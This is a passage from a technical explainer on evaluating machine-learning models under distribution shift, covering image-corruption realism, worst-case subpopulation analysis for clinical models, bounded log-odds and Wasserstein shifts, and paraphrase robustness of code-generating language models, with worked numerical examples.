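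The size of the change in pixel values is a poor substitute for such checks. On small photographs, Kalita and Singh found that brightening changed pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did (19.1 against 9.3), yet compression changed 21.7% of the models' answers and brightening only 2.8%.

Unrealistic alterations can also favour the wrong model. Thomas and colleagues compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM on the same driving route. With simple changes to the picture, such as blur or added brightness, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that used distance or physically based scene structure, such as fog and rain, DROID-SLAM did better in all 33. A developer who ran only the simple tests would probably have chosen DPVO. Only data from real conditions can show which set of tests leads to the better choice.

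That comparison is still needed when physical modelling is used. According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), the toolkit's operational realism was still being validated in February 2026. Its developers recommend it for early screening but advise against using it for certification or for precise predictions of performance in the field. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* suggests using the results to decide which real data to collect.

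Some effects do the most harm in combination. Hefny and colleagues found that fog at night degraded performance much more than fog or darkness alone. The order in which software applies the effects also matters. In a real camera, fog and the lens blur the light before the sensor adds noise. If software adds the noise first and then averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, it cuts independent noise to a third and makes the picture too clean. Darkening a daytime photograph causes a similar error because it also reduces the noise, whereas a real camera at night amplifies noise along with the signal. NRTK's developers warn that even effects applied in a sensible order may not reproduce what happens when those effects occur together.

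Tests on recorded images also leave out the vehicle's reactions. If fog makes a tractor brake late for a person, its next picture will show the person closer, but the next recorded image will be unchanged. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore sets out a sequence of tests, starting with altered recordings. The next stage checks whether the vehicle's computer can apply the alterations fast enough, and the last applies them to live camera and lidar (laser scanner) data from a real vehicle. Brown and colleagues recommend varying the real condition itself where possible. To test speech recognition, for example, a person can repeat a phrase in rooms with different levels of background noise.

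A test is much less useful if the model has already trained on the same alterations. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not make a model robust to other types, so a model that scores well on a familiar blur may not do so on a new one. They provide four additional corruptions for developers who want to check their progress: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and altered colour saturation.

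This problem can arise by accident when developers and evaluators use the same tools. NRTK's developers recommend the toolkit for both creating training data and comparing models' robustness. An evaluator should therefore ask which alterations and severities the developer used, and keep some types of alteration secret. Keeping only the test images secret is not enough, because a model trained on simulated fog may have learned the particular look of that fog, which will be the same in every new image.

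## Finding the part of the test population where the model does worst

Some shifts change how often each kind of input occurs without making any single input look unusual. For example, a hospital may start ordering a blood test for more of its patients. An evaluator could test a model at several hospitals with different practices, but collecting the data is expensive, and the hospitals may also differ in other ways. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) instead uses the test data the evaluator already has to look for the *subpopulation* (a group of cases defined by stated characteristics) on which the model does worst. A hospital whose patients and practices resembled that subpopulation could expect similarly poor results.

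The user chooses which variables Z keep a fixed distribution, which variables W may change, and what share *s* of the sample the subpopulation must contain. To study test ordering, for example, the user would fix the distribution of age and disease and let test orders vary. The model stays the same throughout.

### The worst 60% of patients

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease. Doctors order a blood test for 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and a model then diagnoses each patient from their record.

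| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 35% | 5% |
| Sick, not tested | 15% | 40% |
| Healthy, tested | 15% | 30% |
| Healthy, not tested | 35% | 5% |

A model that treats the order itself as a sign of disease would make errors like these. Its average error is

0.35 × 5% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.35 × 5% = 14%.

To find out how much worse the model could do if doctors ordered tests differently, the evaluator holds the disease rate fixed and looks for the worst 60% of patients. Out of every 100 sick patients, the method keeps the 60 with the highest expected error, which are all 30 without a test and 30 of the 70 with one. Their error is (30 × 40% + 30 × 5%) / 60 = 22.5%. Out of every 100 healthy patients, it keeps all 30 with a test and 30 of the 70 without one, for an error of (30 × 30% + 30 × 5%) / 60 = 17.5%. Sick and healthy patients still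 each make up half of the group, so the error on the worst 60% is 20%. In this subpopulation, half of the sick and half of the healthy have had a test, so knowing whether a test was ordered no longer helps predict disease.

The worst 30% contains only untested sick patients and tested healthy ones. Its error is (40% + 30%) / 2 = 35%.

Fixing the disease rate matters when the share is smaller still. If the disease rate could vary too, the worst 15% would consist entirely of untested sick patients, with an error of 40%. That figure describes a hospital where everyone is ill, which has little to do with how doctors order tests. With the disease rate fixed, the error stays at 35%. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same effect in a real diagnostic model. When they let patients' characteristics vary, the worst 60% had a very different mix of ages from the full sample, but when they let only test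 orders vary, the mix of ages stayed the same.

### The formula

Let μ(w, z) be the model's average loss on cases with W = w and Z = z, and let h(w, z), a number from 0 to 1, be the fraction of those cases that the method selects. The *worst-case loss*, the highest average error over a stated set of possible distributions, is

R = maximum over h of (1/s) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)],

subject to

E[h(W, Z) | Z = z] = s for every z,

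where E is the average over the test distribution. The constraint takes the same share of cases from every group with the same fixed characteristics, so the distribution of Z cannot change. For the worst 60% in the example, h is 1 for the untested sick and the tested healthy, and 30/70 = 0.43 for everyone else.

The share s also limits how common any combination can become among cases with the same fixed characteristics, to at most 1/s times its original frequency. With a share of 60%, the factor is 1.67, so untested patients can rise from 30% to at most 50% of sick patients.

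Trying every possible h is impractical when there are many variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore use an equivalent formula,

R = E[(1/s) · max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) + η(Z)],

in which η(z) is a cut-off: the method selects cases whose expected loss is above it, and enough of those exactly at it to make up the share. For the sick patients in the example, η is 5%, and the formula gives (0.3 × 35%) / 0.6 + 5% = 22.5%, as before.

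### Estimating the worst case from data

The evaluator can see whether the model was right about each patient but has to estimate μ, the average loss on patients of each kind. If W and Z include age and medical history, hardly any two patients may be alike. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the test data into equal parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from W and Z. Its predictions serve as μ.
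3. On the same parts, estimate the cut-off η for each value of Z.
4. In the part set aside, select the patients whose predicted loss exceeds their cut-off.
5. Calculate the worst-case loss from the formula, and correct it using the actual losses of the selected patients.
6. Set each of the other parts aside in turn, and average the results.

The correction in step 5 matters because the second model makes errors too. Suppose it predicts an error of 30% for untested sick patients, when the true figure is 40%. The formula then gives an error of 30% for the worst 30% of the sick. But the selected patients actually have an error of 40%, so the correction adds the missing 10 percentage points.

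In the example, all 70 tested sick patients have the same expected error, so the method needs a way to pick 30 of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each predicted loss, which changes the worst-case loss by at most the largest number they allow.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) present a closely related method without fixed variables and dispute the statistics of the earlier paper. Subbaswamy and colleagues base the confidence intervals for their corrected estimate on the claim that small errors in the predicted losses and the cut-off barely affect it. Li and colleagues say that the proof of this claim contains errors and that the estimate does not appear to have this property, because the cut-off would need its own correction. However, the true cut-off is the value of η that minimises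 the formula, so a small error in it should hardly change the result. This supports the original estimate but does not settle whether the whole proof is sound.

### Predicting accuracy at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis. Their data covered 278,947 emergency department encounters at one hospital, Hospital A, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. They held out a sample of 10,000 patients for evaluation. Their "classical" model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained in the ordinary way on vital signs, laboratory tests, age and gender. They fixed sepsis, age and gender, and let test orders vary.

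Hospital B belongs to the same network and has similar patients, but its doctors order more tests. The ordering rate was 11% at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, and the difference was in tests for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. In Hospital A's data, the ordering rate in the worst subpopulation rose as its share shrank, and matched Hospital B's 23% at a share of 39%. The researchers therefore took the estimated accuracy on the worst 39% as the lowest to expect at Hospital B. The model's actual accuracy there was lower than at Hospital A, roughly equal to the estimate and well within its 95% confidence interval.

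This is encouraging because the estimate used nothing from Hospital B except its ordering rate. But the method gives a lower limit on accuracy rather than a forecast, so the close agreement may be partly luck. An ordering rate also gives little information about which patients are tested. In the patient example, doctors test 50% of patients in the full sample, the worst 60% and the worst 30%, but the error is 14%, 20% and 35% respectively.

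Sepsis was also more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% accurate at Hospital B, regardless of what the doctors ordered. The difference in sepsis rates could also explain some of the real model's loss of accuracy. The comparison covers one pair of hospitals, and more pairs would be needed to show how often the estimate holds.

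### Comparing models and finding unsafe conditions

The researchers also trained a robust model, designed to withstand changes in how clinicians order tests. During training, they weighted the patients so that test orders were roughly unrelated to sepsis, age and gender. They then measured each model's accuracy on the subpopulations where it did worst. The robust model's advantage grew as these subpopulations got smaller, but it was statistically significant only when they made up 10% or less of the test population.

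The worst 10% of the sample contains 1,000 patients. Because the sepsis rate is fixed, only about 21 of them have sepsis. Those 21 can account for at most about 2 percentage points of any difference in accuracy, and anything beyond that would have to come from patients without sepsis. A hospital choosing between the models would also want to know how many sepsis cases each one misses.

The classical model was also compared with qSOFA, a simple score that clinicians use to spot patients who are getting worse. On the classical model's own worst subpopulations, it was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every share of the test population examined. This is a demanding test because the method selected those patients for the classical model's poor performance on them. But accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case of sepsis as equally bad, so the result doesn't establish that the model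 is safer.

As the worst subpopulation's share of the test population shrank, the correlation between sepsis and test orders within it weakened. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude from this that the classical model will do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. They add that even doubling the ordering rate caused only a small loss of accuracy.

### Describing the worst group in words

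A correlation or a list of selected patients is a vague basis for a warning label, so *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) adds a step to the method. The extended method, AFISP, finds the subpopulation where the model does worst, then trains a classifier made of short rules to tell its members from everyone else. Each rule combines up to three characteristics, such as "sepsis and anaemia", to describe a group that a doctor can recognise.

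One test of AFISP used a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, with data on 60,998 encounters at five hospitals and 91 characteristics. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the 5% of the test population where it did worst. In the worst 10%, AFISP identified 13 groups with an AUROC significantly below 0.944, the score of a simpler model. The lowest AUROC was 0.81, for a group of 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by a combination of characteristics, so an evaluator who checked one characteristic at a time would have missed them.

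The alternative is to check every combination of characteristics, which is more thorough but much slower when there are many of them. A program called SliceFinder examined all 34,716 groups defined by one or two characteristics and reported 748 with poor performance, many of which overlapped heavily. In a simulation with one planted group, the published detection rates are 94.6% for SliceFinder and 83.4% for AFISP. Neither rate is possible, because the simulation had 50 trials and could only produce multiples of 2%. Both are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, which correspond to 49 and 43 successes, or 98% and 86%.

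The 13 groups still need to be confirmed on new patients, because the same encounters were used both to find the groups and to measure the model's performance on them. All five hospitals also belonged to one network.

### What the data do not contain

The method can make recorded events more or less common, but it cannot add new ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. Emergency department data therefore cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care. If the hospital in the patient example had never tested a healthy person, the method could not have found the 30% error among tested healthy patients, and the model would have looked safer than it was.

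The method also assumes that the other variables depend on W and Z in the same way as before. If doctors start testing more healthy people, it assumes the model will be wrong about 30% of them, as it was about the healthy people they already tested. But doctors probably tested those people because something looked wrong, and the model might make fewer mistakes on the others. To represent a change in ordering practice, the method has to fix whatever influences both the orders and the other data. The sepsis study fixed only sepsis, age and gender. If doctors also order lactate tests for patients with a racing heart, a subpopulation with more lactate tests will have more of those patients, so its patients differ as well as its doctors' habits.

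Estimating the worst-case loss for a small share of the test population requires a large sample. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate contains the factor 1/s², which is 100 for a share of 10%. The model that predicts losses may also underestimate them for a rare group with high losses, which makes the estimated worst-case loss too low. This error is dangerous because it hides the cases the evaluator is looking for. For cases as rare as the depot's crouching mechanics, staged tests are a better choice.

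### Choosing the share

Li and colleagues suggest basing the share on the size of a group for which the model must perform well. In data on patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or older of every race. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the sample, so they chose a share of 5%.

If no group is an obvious choice, testers can start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share of the test population for which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. In the patient example, the error on the worst share *s* is 5% + 9%/s, for any share from 30% to 100%. If the hospital can accept an error of 17%, the smallest share is 75%, since 5 + 9/0.75 = 17.

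This result is easier for an operator to use when expressed as a testing rate. With a share of 75%, no combination can become more than 1.33 times as common among the sick or among the healthy. The untested can therefore rise from 30% to at most 40% of the sick, and the tested from 30% to at most 40% of the healthy. A hospital with the same disease rate and the same error rates in each group stays within 17% if its doctors test at least 60% of their sick patients and at most 40% of their healthy ones.

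### When no hospital resembles the worst case

The same translation shows that small shares can correspond to unrealistic conditions. The worst 30% in the example corresponds to a hospital whose doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. No real hospital would do that, so the 35% error is not a useful warning.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows how easily this happens. If doctors test a proportion *p* of a group, a subpopulation with share *s* can have any testing rate in that group from (p − 1 + s)/s to p/s, within the limits of 0 and 100%. For the sick patients in the example, a share of 60% allows rates from 50% to 100%, and a share of 30% allows any rate. In general, every testing policy becomes possible once the share is below both the proportion of healthy patients who are tested and the proportion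 of sick patients who are not. In the paper's own example, the worst 20% already had the same absurd pattern, in which doctors tested all of the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

Larger shares can mislead too. Suppose a hospital starts ordering more tests, so that it tests 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. This doubles the number of healthy patients tested, so covering the change requires a share of 50% or less, and the error on the worst 50% is 5% + 9%/0.5 = 23%. The hospital's actual error would be 8.5% among the sick and 20% among the healthy, or 14.25% on average, almost the same as before. The 23% is the error at a different hospital, one that tests 60% of the healthy but only 40% of the sick. Any share small enough to include the likely change also includes this unlikely one.

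An evaluator should therefore report the testing rates for sick and healthy patients next to every worst-case loss, so that doctors can judge whether a hospital with those rates could exist. If not, the evaluator can choose a larger share of the test population or, as Thams and colleagues propose, directly limit how much doctors' ordering of tests may change.

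## Shifting one mechanism by a stated amount

Thams and colleagues keep worst cases plausible by having the tester name the mechanism that changes, such as how doctors order tests, and limit how far it may change. Everything else stays as it is in the test data. In the patient example, the average error was 14% when doctors tested 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A tester might ask what the error would be at a hospital with a smaller laboratory budget, where doctors order fewer tests for everyone.

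### Log-odds

Subtracting 40 percentage points from both testing rates would leave the healthy with a rate of −10%. The method therefore changes the *log-odds* of testing instead. If the probability of a test is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are

η = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85 and 30% has −0.85. To apply a shift of size δ, the tester adds δ to the log-odds and converts back:

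p_δ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η + δ))).

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72.

Log-odds also make changes to rare and common events easier to compare. Thams and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities of 0.01% and 60%. Adding 10 percentage points to each raises the second to 70%, which may be realistic, but makes the first about a thousand times as likely. The log-odds shift that raises 60% to 70% raises 0.01% to only 0.016%.

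Few doctors think in log-odds, so the tester can instead ask a hospital how far its overall testing rate might fall and look up the matching δ. This works because, when the same shift applies to every patient, each value of δ corresponds to exactly one overall rate. In the patient example, a δ of −1 lowers the overall rate from 50% to 30%, and a δ of +1 raises it to 70%.

### Why direction matters

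With δ = −1, doctors test 46.2% of the sick and 13.6% of the healthy. The model's error rate in each of the four groups is the same as before, so its average error is

0.5 × (0.462 × 5% + 0.538 × 40%) + 0.5 × (0.136 × 30% + 0.864 × 5%) = 16.1%.

The table gives the error for other shifts. Its last column is an approximation explained below.

| Shift δ | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Average error | Approximate error |
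|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 24% | 5% | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| −1 | 46% | 14% | 16.1% | 16.3% |
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| +1 | 86% | 54% | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| +2 | 95% | 76% | 15.5% | 16.9% |

Cutting tests does more harm than adding them, because it leaves more sick patients untested, and the model misses 40% of those. Extra tests reduce errors among the sick but increase them among the healthy, and at δ = +1 the two effects almost cancel. At δ = +0.4, the error falls slightly, to 13.8%. Thams and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulated hospital. Reporting only the size of a shift would hide this difference.

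### Reweighting the test data

Real test data seldom come as a table of four groups with known error rates. The tester has individual records, each with the model's loss, and can estimate the loss after a shift by giving more weight to the kinds of patient that would become more common. The weight of a record is the probability of its test order after the shift divided by the probability before it. For n records with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the estimate is

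(w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / n.

For δ = −1, a tested sick patient has a weight of 0.462/0.7 = 0.66 and an untested one has a weight of 0.538/0.3 = 1.79. The weights for healthy patients are 0.45 and 1.23. These weights reproduce the 16.1%. If testing also depends on age and other characteristics, the tester has to fit a second model to estimate the original probabilities. The tester needs only the diagnostic model's losses, not access to the model itself.

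Large weights make the estimate unreliable because a few records determine most of it. A common rule of thumb is to calculate an effective sample size by dividing the number of records by the average squared weight. For δ = −1, the average squared weight is 1.2, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 834. Even a much larger shift would not make the estimate very unreliable here, because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the weight of an untested sick patient to 1/0.3 = 3.3.

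A continuous variable such as age has no such limit. If age follows a bell curve and the tester raises its mean by δ standard deviations, a patient who is z standard deviations above the old mean gets a weight of exp(δz − δ²/2). The average squared weight is exp(δ²), so 10,000 records have an effective sample size of 3,679 for a shift of one standard deviation, 183 for two and about 1 for three. Shifting many mechanisms at once causes a similar problem even if each variable has only two values, because the weights multiply.

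### The second-order approximation

Thams and colleagues offer an alternative that uses no weights. It describes how the loss changes near the original distribution, where there are plenty of data, and extends that trend. If δ is a list of shifts, one for each quantity that may change, the approximation is

loss after shift ≈ original loss + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g contains the slopes of the loss at δ = 0 and H contains its curvatures.

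The tester can calculate both the slope and the curvature from ordinary test data. When every patient's log-odds of having a test shift by the same amount, the slope is the covariance between the loss and having a test, calculated among patients with the same characteristics and then averaged. It is negative if tested patients tend to have lower losses than similar untested ones. The curvature is calculated the same way, except that "having a test" is replaced by the squared difference between whether a test was ordered (1 or 0) and its expected value.

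In the patient example, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (5 − 40) = −7.35 percentage points among the sick and 0.3 × 0.7 × (30 − 5) = 5.25 among the healthy. The slope is their average, −1.05. The curvature works out at 2.52, so the approximate error, in percent, is

14 − 1.05δ + 1.26δ².

In the table, this estimate is within 0.2 points of the true error for shifts of 1 but 2.1 points too high at δ = −2. At δ = −3 it gives 28.5%, which is impossible because the error would be only 22.5% even if doctors tested nobody.

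The approximation therefore accepts a systematic error in exchange for a smaller random error. Thams and colleagues compare the two methods by estimating the mean of a variable with a bell-shaped distribution after a shift. For a shift of one standard deviation, the variance of the reweighting estimate is 12.6/n and that of the approximation is 9.8/n. For a shift of three standard deviations, the variances are about 300,000/n and 350/n.

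### Searching for the worst bounded shift

The approximation also makes it easy to search for the worst shift. The tester sets a bound λ on the combined size of the shifts, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, and looks for the combination within that bound with the highest approximate loss. Standard programs solve this problem quickly even with many shifts. Searching with the reweighted loss is much harder, because the search can get stuck at a combination that has a higher loss than those near it but not the highest within the bound.

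Suppose the tester lets the testing rates of sick and healthy patients shift separately, with a bound of 1. The search lowers the log-odds of testing by 0.84 for sick patients and raises them by 0.55 for healthy ones. Doctors then test 50% of the sick and 43% of the healthy, and the true error is 19.0%, while the approximation gives 19.2%. Doctors can judge whether any hospital tests patients this way.

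If they say no, the tester can tighten the limits and search again. Thams and colleagues show this with a simulated model that is 75% accurate. With almost no limits, its accuracy falls to 16%, but only if doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Limiting how differently testing may change for the two groups raises the worst accuracy to 50%, at a hospital that tests nobody. When they allow only a uniform change and keep the overall testing rate from falling below about 30%, the worst accuracy is 69%. Because the limits affect the result so much, a report of the worst case should state them and who judged them realistic.

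### A test on face images

Thams and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. They used a program that generates artificial faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, glasses or a smile, so they could produce new images under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy. Eight attributes could shift, by different amounts for different groups of people. For example, baldness had separate shifts for young women, older women, young men and older men. There were 31 shifts in total, and the vector they formed could have a length of at most 2.

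The team repeated the search on 100 sets of 1,000 images. On average, the shifts found with the approximation reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, and those found by reweighting reduced it to 88.9%. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the simulations and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

One of these shifts increased the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and reduced the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. The classifier's performance dropped more under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same length, which suggests that it relied on baldness and lipstick.

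Reweighting was also a poor guide to the harm done by the shifts it found, predicting an accuracy of 82.1% where the true figure was 88.9%. A search that tries many shifts tends to pick one whose estimated loss is too high by chance. A fresh set of images would give a fairer estimate. Larger bounds made the problem much worse, as these average accuracies show:

| Bound λ | Shift found with the approximation: true accuracy | Same shift, estimated by reweighting | Same shift, estimated by the approximation | Shift found by reweighting: true accuracy | Same shift, estimated by reweighting |
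|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 65.8% | 60.1% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 62.5% | 46.6% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

Thams and colleagues recommend finding the shift with the approximation and then estimating its effect by reweighting. These estimates were within 2.3 points of the truth at every bound, although the approximation's estimate was slightly closer at a bound of 4. At bounds above 6, searching by reweighting found more harmful shifts, so a tester who needs a large bound should try both searches.

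At a bound of 8, accuracy fell by 23 points on average, but that bound is very large. Spread evenly over the 31 shifts, it would multiply or divide each of the odds by about 4. The experiment shows that the method can find harmful shifts and estimate their effects, but not that real populations differ in these ways.

### Assumptions and false confidence

The test data must include every variable that shifts and every variable the shift depends on, such as age if doctors consider it when ordering tests.

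The shifting variable's distribution must also belong to a family with a suitable mathematical form. Variables with a limited number of categories always meet this condition, but it limits how continuous ones, such as age or blood pressure, can be modelled. The other mechanisms must stay fixed. In the face experiment, the method could change how many people wore glasses but not how glasses look in a photograph. Like the search for the worst subpopulation, the method cannot add new kinds of cases.

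Thams and colleagues warn that the method can create false confidence, because the worst-case loss will be too low if the chosen shifts leave out an important change. For example, a tester who varied only how doctors order laboratory tests would learn nothing about the effect of a new laboratory machine that reads too high. They add that a model with a low worst-case loss may still be unacceptable for other reasons, such as implicitly using a patient's race.

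### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

A machine that reads too high produces values that may not occur anywhere in the old data. To test for this, the evaluator has to change the records themselves. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much change that takes. It is the least cost of moving one distribution into another, where moving a case farther costs more. In the version used here,

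W(P, Q)² = minimum over all ways of pairing P with Q of the average of ‖x − x′‖²,

where x is a case from P, x′ is the case from Q that it is paired with, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them.

Three patients aged 40, 50 and 60 have a mean age of 50. A tester can raise the mean to 55 by giving the oldest patient more weight, but no patient will be over 60. Adding five years to each age also gives a mean of 55, and the oldest patient is then 65, which is older than anyone in the data. The average squared change in age is 25, so the 2-Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted ages is the square root of 25, or 5 years, the smallest possible for this change in the mean.

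Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, use this idea to test finished models. The tester chooses a target, such as a higher mean age, and the method finds the distribution that meets it at the smallest Wasserstein distance from the data. If Φ is the quantity whose mean the tester sets, each case y moves to the point x that minimises

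‖x − y‖² − λΦ(x),

with λ chosen so that the new mean equals the target.

To shift the mean of a single feature, the method adds the same amount to that feature in every record. To shift the average brightness of a set of images, it adds the same amount to every pixel, as an ordinary brightness test does. The method is more useful when the target involves several features. For instance, to raise the average product of age and working hours, it changes both in each record by the smallest amounts that achieve the target.

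The smallest move may be unrealistic. For example, adding ten years to everyone's age leaves their education, jobs and marital status unchanged. Monteiro and Loubes also test extreme targets, up to a mean equal to the 95th percentile of the original values. For age, this would make the average person older than almost everyone in the original data.

### What the moved data showed

The correct answer for a shifted case may be unknown. For example, nobody knows what a particular 40-year-old would earn at 50. Monteiro and Loubes therefore measure how often a model's predictions change rather than how often they are wrong.

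In one experiment, several kinds of model were trained on data about 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Raising the mean age increased the number of predicted high earners until the mean was close to 50. Raising the average level of education also increased the number. Shifting either feature changed nearly 10% of predictions, but many of these changes may have been correct, since income does depend on age and education.

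The clothing images in another test do have known answers, because changing an image's brightness doesn't change the item it shows. The model, a small image classifier, was 91% accurate on the original test images. Brightening them changed almost 20% of its answers, while darkening them had little effect. Monteiro and Loubes do not report accuracy on the brightened images, but their figures put it between about 71% and 89%, depending on how many of the changed answers were originally wrong. The model also answered "bag" more often on the brightened images, and they interpret this as better recognition of bags. But the number of bags was the same, so some of the extra answers could be other items misclassified as bags.

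In the income data, raising everyone's capital gains also made the same model look fairer than it is, by bringing the share of women predicted to be high earners closer to the share of men. A developer could hide a bias by supplying such test data, which is another reason for the evaluator to choose the data.

Monteiro and Loubes compared their method, which moves the records, with one that reaches the same mean by reweighting them. With both methods, longer working hours led to more predictions of high income, but the effect was larger with reweighting. This is probably because people who work long hours also differ in education and occupation, so giving them more weight changes those features too, whereas moving the records changes only the hours. Reweighting is therefore suited to testing for a site with a different mix of people, and moving the records to testing for a change in measurement,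 such as a thermometer that reads half a degree too high.

### Combining the two

Monteiro and Loubes do not search for the most harmful change. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, do, by looking for the distribution with the highest loss within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. In a closely related version, which replaces the fixed limit with a penalty, each case x moves to the point v that maximises

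ℓ(v) − ‖v − x‖² / (2γ).

A larger γ reduces the penalty for movement, so cases move farther. The result also depends on the units. If a record contains age in years and income in dollars, a one-year change is penalized as much as a one-dollar change unless the tester rescales them. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes the aim as increasing loss through a "geometrically plausible" shift, but a small change in a record's numbers can still produce a record that could not occur.

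In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) let a single test change both the values in each case and the weight it carries. They point to earlier studies in which models that withstood changes in the mix of cases still failed on corrupted data. As when choosing a share of the test population, the tester sets the highest acceptable loss, then finds the smallest change that reaches it.

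The same approach works when only one mechanism shifts. In the patient example, the error reaches the hospital's limit of 17% when the log-odds of being tested fall by 1.3 or rise by 3.7 for every patient. The model therefore stays within the limit as long as the hospital tests about 25% to 97% of all its patients, a range its managers can compare with their own records.

When cases can move as well as change in weight, the tester has to decide how much movement counts as equal to a given change in weight. Blanchet and colleagues control this with two adjustable penalties, one on movement and one on changes in weight. Making either penalty infinite rules out that kind of change. When both are finite, the smallest harmful change depends on their values, so two models are comparable only if the tester uses the same penalties for both.

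## Testing language models, agents and robots under changed conditions

The methods described so far start from test data that represent the training distribution. Testers of large language models, which learn to produce text from a vast collection of writing, often have no such data. The collection may include much of the public web as well as private material, and developers seldom publish a full list of its contents. Testers therefore cannot tell whether a reworded question or an unusual screen is new to the model, but they can vary the conditions of use and compare performance with and without the change.

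A drop in performance under changed conditions shows that the model is sensitive to the change. Steady performance is harder to interpret because the model may have encountered the change in training, as with familiar image corruptions.

*Agents*, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as tapping through a phone app, are even harder to test because each action affects the input they receive next. An early mistake can lead to a screen that no tester planned for. Many agents also choose their outputs partly at random, so two runs under identical conditions can end differently.

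### Rewording a programming task

Programmers often describe what they need in ordinary language and let a language model write the code. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) measure how far the description can change before the program behaves differently. They use "micro" for changes to a single input and "macro" for comparisons between broad scenarios, such as driving in rain and in fog.

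Let t be the original description, x a paraphrase of it and d(x, t) the distance between them. The model fails on x if the program it writes for x behaves differently from the one it wrote for t. *Micro operational robustness* is a pair of averages, taken over all the test cases, of these two distances:

Δ(t) = the smallest d(x, t) among paraphrases on which the model fails,

∇(t) = the largest d(x, t) among paraphrases on which the model succeeds, and closer than which it never fails.

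Suppose a description has four paraphrases, at distances of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, and the model fails only on the one at 0.50. Then Δ is 0.50 and ∇, the size of the safe zone, is 0.35. The success at 0.60 does not count, because the model has already failed at a shorter distance. There is a gap between Δ and ∇ because sentences change a word at a time. With images, the two distances coincide, because a tester can always make a version between two others.

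The search for these distances works as follows:

1. Replace up to five words of the description, each with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a system that represents words as lists of numbers based on which words occur together.
2. Sort the paraphrases by their distance from the original.
3. Have the model write a program for the original and then for each paraphrase, starting with the nearest.
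4. Generate test inputs from both programs, and run both programs on all of them.
5. Stop at the first paraphrase whose program gives a different result. If there is none, make more paraphrases and continue.

Paul and colleagues ran the search on 900 Java tasks. Each task had 236 paraphrases on average, but the search needed only 14 or 15 calls to the model. The search was still slow, because generating the test inputs took more than five minutes per paraphrase, or nearly an hour and a half per task.

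On average, a model's program changed after the search replaced two or three words with their second or third nearest neighbours. The most robust of the four models, Gemini Pro 1.0, had a safe zone of 0.50 and failed at 0.53, while Llama 2 had a safe zone of 0.37 and failed at 0.40. All four models are now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern across tasks may hold for longer. Robustness fell as the reference solution became more complex, and it was lower for multi-threading and data structures than for simple work with text.

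Some of these failures may be due to the paraphrases rather than the model. GloVe's neighbours are words that occur in similar contexts, and they aren't always synonyms. The second nearest neighbour of "write" is "read", and one paraphrase includes the instruction "replace a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues deliberately keep ungrammatical paraphrases because people make mistakes when they type. But few people would type "protagonist" when they meant a letter or digit, and a model that responds differently to "read" and "write" may be right to do so. Before relying on these distances, a tester should have someone read the paraphrases on which the model failed.

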